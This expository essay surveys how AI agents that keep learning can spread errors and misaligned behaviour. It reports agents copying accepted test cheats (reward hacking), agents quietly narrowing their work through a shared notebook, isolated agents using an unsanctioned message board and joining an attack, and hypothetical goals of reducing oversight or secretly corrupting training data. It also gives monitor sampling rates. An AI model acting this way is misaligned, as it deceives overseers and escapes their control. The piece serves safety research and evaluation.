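*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper's remedy is to keep the records of what happened but write fresh advice for each task and discard it afterwards. In tests of two models on household chores and online shopping, discarding the advice raised success in all four tests, by 3.3 to 28 points, compared with keeping it. The benefit may come partly from advice that fits the current task better, and the study found only indirect evidence that errors reappeared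 in new advice. Old records can also still mislead the agent, as in the Monday example.

Contrary evidence protects agents better, if the store contains any. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that answered questions using only a shared store. When the store held one false statement and nothing to contradict it, the agents repeated the falsehood 97–99% of the time. When the store also held a true statement that contradicted it, they gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers another 29%. With at least three false statements and one true one, they gave only the false answer 42% of the time.

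A fleet might therefore catch errors that an agent working alone would keep. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose notes from 30 hours of practice included the false belief that it had to throw towers rather than place them. Its score rose when the researchers erased this belief. Other agents had recorded different false beliefs or none, so comparing notes could have exposed the mistake.

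False statements are hard to keep out. The best practical rule in Li and colleagues' tests accepted only new, uncontradicted support from sources labelled as authoritative. With this rule, agents gave false answers 6–9% of the time, compared with 22–47% under other rules that let them answer. But the rule also kept out more than half of the true statements, and it failed when a false statement carried an official label.

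A flaw in a store does not always spread. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) found that a preference for long answers passed through stored records to an older DeepSeek model, but not to a newer DeepSeek model or to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study used only six test tasks, but it suggests that some newer models are less likely to imitate the style of stored examples.

### When agents see a cheat accepted

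Agents can also copy a decision to break a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

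In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had labelled "accepted" if they passed the tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Some of this gap may exist because certain problems make cheating more likely, but Vaid also planted cheats to test their effect directly. With the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, planting one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Many agents cheated even without an example to copy because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

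Many agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat, because it showed them how to pass the test. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

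Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

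A bad lesson spreads if each instance that adopts it passes it on to more than one other on average; otherwise it dies out. If six neighbouring instances see one instance cheat and each has a 10% chance of copying it, that leads to 0.6 new cheaters on average, and cheating fades. At 30% it leads to 1.8, and cheating grows until few honest neighbours are left to convert. If 1,000 instances read about the cheat in a shared store, even a 1% chance of copying it produces ten new cheaters at once, on average.

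The effect was much weaker once a new agent took over. Agents that saw a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent received only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance. The weights never changed, so the experiments show how agents respond to their context and give no evidence of a lasting change in their goals.

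Models also differed in how they responded to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in an earlier study, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). That study also found that agents built on small open models could get stronger closed models to cheat.

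These results probably overstate the risk in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest code could never pass. Most real tasks have an honest solution that works, so agents would also see honest solutions that succeed, and could copy those.

### False lessons planted on purpose

Contributors can also plant false lessons. Microsoft (2026) observed many attempts by companies to make AI assistants remember them and recommend them in later conversations. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several studies in which adversaries put false records into agents' memories.

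A planted entry is less likely to look odd than an honest mistake is, because whoever wrote it wanted agents to believe it. Copilot reduces the risk of planted entries by letting only people who can change the code contribute facts about it, but this doesn't help if a trusted contributor is dishonest or has lost control of an account.

### Noticing and containing an error

| | One context | Shared store | Weights |
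|---|---|---|---|
| How people notice | The user sees a bad result | Several users report the same failure, or an audit finds the entry | Complaints or changes in fleet-wide statistics |
| Quickest remedy | Start a new session | Disable the entry | Add an instruction to every context |
| Fuller remedy | Delete any saved notes | Remove summaries and records that the entry influenced | Restore an old checkpoint or retrain |
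| Time taken | Seconds, once the user notices | Seconds for the entry, perhaps much longer for its effects | About a day to restore GPT-4o; months to trace the goblins |

An error in one context is the easiest to contain, but people may not recognise it as part of a pattern. Suppose a wrong lesson causes one task in 1,000 to fail. An instance that does 100 tasks a day will have one such failure about every ten days, and its user may blame bad luck. If 10,000 instances have the same lesson, the fleet will have about 40 such failures in the first hour. An operator who compares failures across customers could find the error within hours.

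This works only if people recognise the results as failures. They notice a rejected date because it produces an error message, but they give flattery a thumbs-up. Cursor's engineers noticed Composer's needless questions because they were tracking how often it edited code, but a developer can't track every behaviour that might change.

After an operator deletes a wrong lesson from a shared memory store, copies and summaries of it can remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes this as an open problem. An operator who has recorded which sessions used the lesson can at least recheck those sessions. If the wrong lesson is in the model's weights, a developer can restore the previous checkpoint without finding the cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, provided that checkpoint doesn't have the same fault.

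With both GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by adding an instruction to the context. This leaves the habit in the weights, so it can return when the instruction is removed. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin instruction from its coding agent, for users who want the goblin habit back.

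## Could goals and values drift as instances learn from one another?

OpenAI's goblin habit was harmless, but a change in a model's goals could spread in much the same way. A change in goals or values affects what an agent tries to achieve, or is willing to do, across many kinds of task, whereas a lesson about date formats affects only one. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Developers test for misalignment before release, but a model that keeps learning could become misaligned afterwards, and shared learning could spread the change to thousands of instances.

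### Rewards, reflection and spread

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways goals and values could drift: through what the work rewards, conclusions agents reach about their own goals, and contact between instances.

A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but a model that learns on the job gets better at whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become more manipulative. Meta's assistant showed a mild version of this when it learned affectionate goodbyes from the heart reactions. The effect may also spread well beyond the task that caused it. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, models that learned to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. A wholesaler's agent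 rewarded for winning refunds from carriers might learn to exaggerate the damage, and then become less honest with the wholesaler's own staff.

Reflection could change an agent's goals without any reward. Suppose an agent's instructions are to keep costs low and treat carriers fairly, and the two conflict over a disputed fee. The agent reasons that fairness only means keeping to the contract, and saves that conclusion. Agents that later read the note stop making any allowance the contract doesn't require. The essay uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for this process, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this too, for example when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total welfare. They may then care more about animals or, in an extreme version, conclude that killing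 everyone would be good because it would end suffering.

Saved memories make conclusions like these last beyond one session, and shared memories pass them on to other instances. Anthropic intends some reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, it hopes that Claude will examine its values and endorse them. The essay acknowledges that several other researchers disagree with its view of where reflection would lead.

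Instances can already influence one another indirectly. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona in other chats. A shared memory would remove the need for a human go-between. Rewards, reflection and shared memory could also reinforce one another if an agent picked up a bad habit from a reward, turned it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and saved the goal where other instances would read it.

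### Goals that favour their own spread

Some goals may spread much more easily than others. As Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an instance with a long-term goal has a reason to give later instances the same goal, because they can help achieve it. Most other traits provide no such reason. Mallen thinks many long-term goals would be dangerous because they involve seeking long-term influence.

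Suppose that, among a million instances, 100 are fond of semicolons and another 100 have acquired the goal of reducing human oversight. If one instance in the first group saves a note about punctuation and half of those in the second save a note promoting their goal, the shared store gets one note about punctuation and 50 about reducing oversight. Later instances are then much more likely to read about reducing oversight, even though the two traits started out equally rare. But reading a note isn't the same as adopting its goal, and a store that tests its entries might reject one that doesn't help with any task.

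In Mallen's own example, an AI has a sympathetic motive, because it dislikes some aspect of how its developer treats AI systems. It usually makes only small, harmless changes, but occasionally it writes about this in a memory that people can't read, so that future instances will care more. Over many rounds, the concern could grow strong enough for instances to secretly corrupt the training data of later models.

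Mallen described this risk as speculative, since there were no clear examples. In a later Redwood Research post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, he calls such spread the most plausible way for AI systems to start working consistently against their developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models. A model that became misaligned in training would have to hide it during tests. But tests could miss a goal that arises only in rare situations after release, even if the model hid nothing.

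### A small risk repeated 1,752 times

Values could also drift even if no goal promotes itself. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developer keeps selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests.

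Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 1,752 updates in a year. Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful shift that nobody notices at the time, and the updates are independent. The chance of at least one such shift in the year is

1 − 0.999^1,752 ≈ 83%.

Nobody has measured the true rate, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.01% per update, the chance falls to 16%.

Updating less often might not help, because each update would contain more training. With four updates a year, each would contain 438 times as much. If the risk depends on the amount of training, each of the four would have a 35% chance of causing a harmful shift, and the total risk for the year would still be 83%. If each update instead carried a 0.1% risk regardless of its size, the total would be 0.4%.

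Correction greatly reduces the time a model spends in a harmful state. The 83% figure is the chance that a shift happens at some point, not that it is still there in December. Suppose that after each update, the developer's tests have a 5% chance of finding any existing shift, which the developer then removes. A shift would last 20 updates on average, or about four days, and the model would be in a harmful state about 2% of the time.

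That calculation assumes the tests can detect every kind of shift. If one shift in ten is of a kind they never detect, the chance that the model has at least one of these is 16% after a year and 58% after five years. Clymer and colleagues' central concern is that correction removes the misalignment that tests can detect while the rest accumulates. To prevent this, a developer would have to improve the tests faster than undetectable shifts arise.

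Dependence between updates can lower the 83% figure. Suppose the developer designs the rewards once a month, each design has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, and a faulty design makes all 146 updates in that month harmful. Each update still has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, but the chance of any harm during the year is only about 1.2%, though any harm would affect a whole month of training. Dependence can also make things worse after the first shift, for instance if a model with changed values helps to score the data for the next update.

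It is uncertain whether random changes would tend towards hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues give one reason to expect this: there may be far more ways for a model to be misaligned and look good than to be aligned. They also give the counterargument that misalignment must meet very specific conditions to escape every test, and that most random changes would produce faults people notice and fix.

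They find the evidence mixed. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and training a model against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, and its written reasoning was still mostly benign. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents but might describe more capable ones better.

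A simulation of 10,000 agents suggests that drift can slow down by itself. The agents differed in how quickly they drifted, and some kinds of misalignment were undetectable. At each step, the simulation removed detectably misaligned agents and put aligned ones in their place, with traits inherited from the current population. Fast-drifting agents soon disappeared, so alignment declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. It fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. When few of the initial agents were slow to drift, much more undetectable misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

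A fleet may have less variety for this kind of selection, because its instances differ mainly in their contexts and memories. A developer could create more variety by training several checkpoints, then keep the one whose behaviour changes least.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies of one model may also pass on traits that nobody could find by reading their output. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned models passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

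The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain why a common starting point matters. In a simplified version, a trait corresponds to a small change Δ in the weights, and a matrix *J* describes how the model's outputs on some text respond to small weight changes. The trait then alters those outputs by *J*Δ. If a copy with the original weights takes one training step of size η to match the altered outputs, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the trait is

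Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The copy therefore never moves away from the trait and usually moves towards it, even if the text has nothing to do with owls. If the copy had started from different weights, Δ wouldn't correspond to the same trait.

All instances in a fleet meet this condition, but a user's instructions can give one of them an unusual persona, much as the instruction about owls did. If the developer trains the next checkpoint on that instance's output, the checkpoint could learn some of the persona along with the useful lessons. However, the students in the experiment learned from a single teacher. A fleet's training data would mix output from millions of contexts, which should greatly dilute any trait that few instances have.

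Later work found the effect easy to disrupt. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. A developer could also train on what users wrote instead of on the model's own output, as Echo did with programmers' corrections.

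A shared store of text seems less exposed to this problem. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's context instead of training it on them, the model didn't acquire the trait. But Mallen suspects that agents working in the same codebase might pick up one another's tendencies in a similar way.

### Grok and the message board

Mallen's example of a trait spreading in deployment is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI said an update had restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of users' posts, some of which were extremist. So the episode began with a developer's mistake, and Grok's imitation of users made it worse. A later incident is a better example of spread between instances. When people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier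 posts, and answered "MechaHitler".

In August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation they were taking. The case is strong evidence that agents can find communication channels their developer didn't intend, but it doesn't show that any agent's values changed as a result.

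### Why Anthropic thought spread would be noticed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed this risk in April 2026, before METR's finding and the public release of the Mythos models. It covered Mythos Preview, which was then available only to Anthropic's staff and a few customers. If an instance came across something that gave it a misaligned goal, it would have to edit shared code, send internal messages or ask users to post text for it to pass the goal on. Automated monitors or employees read these channels. Mythos Preview didn't appear to encode its reasoning during training, and recent models often struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor can't read. If material carrying the goal reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably see it. Anthropic also expected that the first attempt would probably either fail to spread far enough or cause misbehaviour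 that was easy to detect.

The argument applies mainly to harm that takes days to happen or can be undone. Anthropic accepted that text could carry hidden meaning, that a model might find an unmonitored channel, and that agents could influence one another on the open internet. It rated the internet route as low risk partly because few people were using Mythos Preview.

How soon monitors would detect such material depends on where it spreads. According to Anthropic's later description of its internal monitoring, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covers nearly all the output that most staff get from the most common agent tools, if the model used extended thinking. Monitors sample only 0.2% of other traffic that shows signs of tool use. If a message appeared in 300 requests in that other traffic, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 45%. At 3,000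 requests, it would be over 99%. The monitor would still have to flag the message, and staff review only about 50 flagged sessions a week.

Mallen thinks Anthropic's analysis was largely right for Mythos Preview but won't hold for long. It relied on the model being poor at long, stealthy plans, and he expects that weakness to disappear soon. He also noticed that Anthropic never referred to the analysis in its overall risk assessment. Recent safety documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not discuss this kind of spread.

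### What changed by August

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later found that each incident it assessed involved a single Claude instance that did not try to coordinate with others, so the higher rating isn't evidence that misalignment had begun to spread. Anthropic's February and April reports each had a section on the limits on such spread. The August report's chapter on misalignment has no such section, although it rates as low the expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

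Some of the reasons Anthropic gave in April had nevertheless weakened. Mythos-class models went on general release in June, so many more people were using them. Anthropic had also found that its scoring software had access to the model's private reasoning in 5.1% of the Mythos Preview training episodes of the kind it examined. This gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks good to a grader. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes this access made the model's reasoning substantially less reliable for monitoring.

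The report also describes something close to a real test of the April argument. As part of its safety research, Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless but makes a model misaligned. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), one agent was uneasy about helping to get around safety monitoring. It wrote in a notebook the agents shared that it would refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones. Other agents read this and did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook.

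The entries were in plain English, so the cause was easy to find once a person looked. But the case shows that people may not read such text promptly, even at a company studying misalignment. It isn't clear that the agents' values were bad. Mowshowitz thinks their reluctance was defensible, given what Anthropic had asked them to do, and that they should have been free to refuse openly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns more generally that quirks harmless in one agent might compound into unwanted results across many.

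### Readable memories and quicker corrections

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers all these risks much less severe if updates are readable and bounded, meaning they can't take the model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. A developer can search written memories for signs of changed goals and, if the weights have stayed frozen, restore the tested model by deleting the memories.

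One disadvantage of text is that if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could copy them and start new agents with the same personality elsewhere, without stealing the model's weights. Readable memories may also be less useful than unreadable ones for very difficult work, such as cancer research. According to the essay, companies will probably avoid releasing agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, but they might use such agents internally, or release them if competitors did.

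Mallen suggests keeping several separate memory stores, resetting them from time to time, and using a monitor that can't read them and so can't pick up the same goals from them. With ten separate stores, a harmful note would reach only a tenth of the fleet, and operators could compare that tenth with the rest. Useful lessons would also reach only a tenth until someone approved them for the others. A monitor without the memories might lack the background to recognize a bad action.

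The routes that spread a bad value can also spread a correction. If one instance behaves badly in an unfamiliar situation, the developer can train on that case and update every instance, which may be more robust than adding a line to the standing instructions. An honest agent with a fuller record of its past actions can explain them better. A reader of the essay points out that what an agent chooses to save may also reveal more about its aims than its answers do.

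It is unclear whether methods that quickly teach a fleet new skills would teach values equally well. A developer could test this by teaching instances to admit mistakes they make when booking freight, then checking whether they also admit mistakes in unrelated work.

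## Can testing and regulation keep up with a model that keeps learning?

Developers and government institutes do much of their safety testing before a model's release, assuming that users will get the same model they tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. A safety institute's report on the abilities and risks of a model it has tested stays accurate only as long as the model does not change.

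### What each kind of learning does to a test result

Such tests usually assume that the model has fixed weights and an empty memory, but in many products the memory is no longer empty. The Oxford essay treats memory as a smaller problem than changing weights, because the weights stay as tested and someone can delete a harmful document. But in Vaid's experiments, agents with fixed weights cheated more than twice as often when their context included one accepted cheat. Tests without that context would have missed the increase.

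Private notes can make one agent differ from the tested model, and a shared store can do the same to thousands of agents. The operator can at least copy the store and repeat the tests with the copy loaded, though the results will go out of date as agents add entries.

When the weights change, even an instance with an empty memory differs from the one the testers had. The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware during its tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so it learns to refuse less. It may also come to recognise the formal style of test questions and behave more cautiously when it sees them. CodeBot's safety training weakens without anyone attacking it, because the same weights hold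 both that training and its skills.

Cursor's coding agent falls between these cases. An ordinary test of one of its checkpoints is valid, but perhaps only for about five hours, until the next checkpoint replaces it.

### The cost of testing every checkpoint

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, a model right at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

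0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, or about 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. A new checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 a year, so testing each one to that standard would take about 53 million clean trials a year.

| Harm rate to rule out | Trials per checkpoint | Per year, quarterly releases | Per year, weekly releases | Per year, a release every five hours |
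|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 15,600 | 530,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 1.6 million | 53 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 12 million | 156 million | 5.3 billion |

Even a model well within the limit would often fail this test. A model with a true rate of 1 harmful result in 20,000 trials has a 78% chance of producing at least one in 30,000 trials. The developer could allow one harmful result, but would then need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

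Running the year's trials may be affordable. At an assumed $1 per task, their 53 million tasks would cost $53 million. Cursor's Tab model handled over seven times as many requests in a single day, although an agent's task costs far more than a code suggestion.

Judging the results could be harder. If a person needed one minute per trial, reviewing each checkpoint would take 500 hours, and the year's work would occupy nearly 500 full-time reviewers. An AI judge would be cheaper, but if it missed half of the harmful results, 30,000 trials with no detected harm would rule out only rates of harm above 1 in 5,000. The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble real use. If customers start giving the agent a new kind of work, the old result may not apply to it.

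Giving each customer its own weights would multiply the amount of testing needed. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model that updates every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year, and testing each one 30,000 times would take nearly 8 trillion trials.

### Testing differences, samples and small releases

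A developer can reduce the number of results that need review by running the old and new checkpoints on the same tasks and examining only the results that differ. If 2% of 30,000 results differ, a reviewer has 600 to judge, which takes ten hours at one minute each instead of 500. This works best when software can compare outcomes, such as the bookings an agent made, because comparing text would also flag harmless changes in wording, which are common.

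Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If every update adds one harmful result per million tasks, no single comparison would show it, but after a year the rate would have risen by about one in 570 tasks. A comparison with the original checkpoint would then show roughly 50 extra failures in 30,000 tasks. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, uses the original deployed version as its reference point. It also counts the individual cases that got worse, which an average can hide, and reports the worst stage in a series of updates. It repeats training with a different random seed to help separate the effect of update order from chance.

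According to the benchmark's paper, a driving plan can get a different result when software compares it with recorded driving than when a vehicle carries it out. Tests of an agent have the same problem, because a different first step can lead to an error message that no old record contains. At least some tests therefore have to let the new checkpoint finish whole tasks.

Another way to reduce the number of trials is to run the full test on only some checkpoints. Testing one a week takes 1.6 million trials a year instead of 53 million. But if a fleet does 10 million tasks a day, and an update just after a weekly test starts causing harm in 1 task in 1,000, about 70,000 tasks would go wrong before the next test. Smaller tests on every checkpoint, like the regression tests Cursor runs before releasing Composer, could catch the more obvious faults sooner.

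In a staged release, the developer first gives the new checkpoint to a small share of instances. With 1% of the same fleet, collecting 30,000 tasks would take about seven hours, longer than Cursor's cycle. With 3%, it would take under two and a half hours. If the checkpoint had the same fault, about 30 of those tasks would go wrong, compared with about 10,000 a day if the whole fleet used it.

Staged release catches only harm that shows up quickly. For example, OpenAI first tried its flattering version of GPT-4o on a small group, who seemed to like it. The customers in the first stage also bear the risk, so a developer should run laboratory tests before releasing anything that could do serious damage. Instances in the first stage need a separate store until the checkpoint passes, because any mistakes they write to the fleet's shared store can reach everyone else before the test is over.

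### Which alignment methods assume a static model?

Chan describes two groups of methods that depend on a model staying the same. The first is safety analysis. Developers run fixed benchmarks, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, and publish the results in a model card, which Chan compares to a nutrition label. The results may not hold once the model changes, and the tests cost too much to run continuously.

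The second group is alignment training, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. Chan argues that developers can't repeat this large and expensive stage after every update. Cursor's practice of running small rounds of reinforcement learning several times a day suggests a partial answer, but those rounds train the model on users' reactions to its code, which is much narrower than teaching honesty or caution. A developer could include some examples of honesty and caution in every round, much as replay protects old skills, but would still have to check that the examples worked.

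Some methods, such as using a classifier to check outputs while the model is in use, don't need a fixed model. Chan notes that probes, which monitor a model's internal activity, can perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. But a probe trained on one checkpoint may become less accurate as later updates change the activity it monitors.

Another method is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change. A wholesaler's agent should use the same date format for a carrier whether the clerk is polite or rude. Testers can check this without knowing the carrier's current format, but an agent that is consistently wrong will pass. Chan says these methods probably aren't enough and that nobody has yet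 applied them to continual learning.

If test sessions enter the training data, frequent testing can also teach the model to pass the tests without becoming safer. Developers can keep test sessions out of training and shared stores, but this is harder if the model learns from everything it does.

In the longer term, Chan hopes to make some parts of a model harder to change than others. People revise their beliefs about a new carrier much more readily than their basic values or the rules of logic. Developers might adapt existing methods for preventing forgetting to protect a model's values in the same way, but they would first have to be confident that those values were right.

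### Testing how a model changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to re-evaluate a general-purpose system after every change, especially if it learns separately from each user. They propose testing the system's trajectory, which is the sequence of behavioural profiles it passes through as it learns. A behavioural profile describes the system's abilities and tendencies at one moment.

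Before release, testers would put the system through long simulated periods of work. For example, a booking agent might serve 100 simulated wholesalers for 200 sessions each, some with honest staff and some with staff who try to corrupt it. Every 20 sessions, the testers would pause its learning and measure its accuracy, honesty and willingness to break rules. The results would show which profiles the agent can reach and how often it reaches them. Testers would also use the results to train a monitor that predicts how deployed agents will change and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

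One long simulation covers many versions of an agent, but testers still need many simulations to detect rare failures. If they simulate 100 agents and none goes wrong, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Among 10,000 real customers, up to about 300 agents could still go wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. Suppose two agents differ by 0.001 on a scale where a difference of 1 means clearly different behaviour, and each update multiplies the difference by 1.05. They will behave clearly differently after about 142 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 47 updates.

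The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on where it starts. If a booking agent's first notes favour one carrier, it may keep choosing that carrier and writing more notes that favour it. If every simulation starts with similar notes, testers won't see what happens when the first notes favour a different carrier. Ruling out both obstacles is much harder than proving that one of them exists, which takes only a single example.

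The paper therefore recommends designing systems that are easier to predict. Developers could approve changes before they take effect, or install circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning. They could also use contractive updates, which shrink differences between agents. If each update multiplied a difference by 0.95 instead of 1.05, small measurement errors would soon stop mattering. But the difference might be a useful lesson that only one agent has learned, and 8% of it would remain after 50 updates. Developers would probably want differences in values and tendencies to fade, but not differences in knowledge, and it isn't clear how to separate them.

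### The EU treats an updated model as the same model

The Oxford essay argues that current regulation assumes a clear line between development and deployment, but this is only partly true of the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as the same model from the start of its main training run, even if its provider (the company responsible for it) later changes it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must continuously assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

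A developer therefore can't avoid its duties by changing the model after release. But a five-hour update doesn't automatically require a new full assessment, and the guidelines don't specify how much testing is enough. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, warns that such thresholds, which California's SB 53 also uses, become less reliable if models gain abilities while in use. The Commission partly addresses this by telling providers to track training compute throughout a model's life. However, an agent can gain abilities from notes in a shared store without any training, so the compute count may never reflect them.

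Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a customer's nightly training takes 10²¹. Even if every night counted towards one modification, the customer would need 10,000 nights, or about 27 years, to reach the threshold.

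The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model will become its providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of further training can weaken a model's safeguards. A developer that hosts a customer's custom weights may still count as the modifier, since the guidelines mention control of the weights as a possible factor.

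A model that keeps learning also raises the question of who is liable for what it learns. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes it discriminate again. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model.

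The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and in November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the trajectory proposal, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel, so the idea has at least one advocate close to the regulators.

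The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as medical devices, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### The FDA approves some changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future updates when they first apply to sell a device. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

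1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the maker will manage data, retrain the software and measure its performance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on images from new cameras, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the cancers in a test set the company never uses for training. The company could then release each passing version without a new application. If it wanted the software to diagnose rashes too, it would need to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover that.

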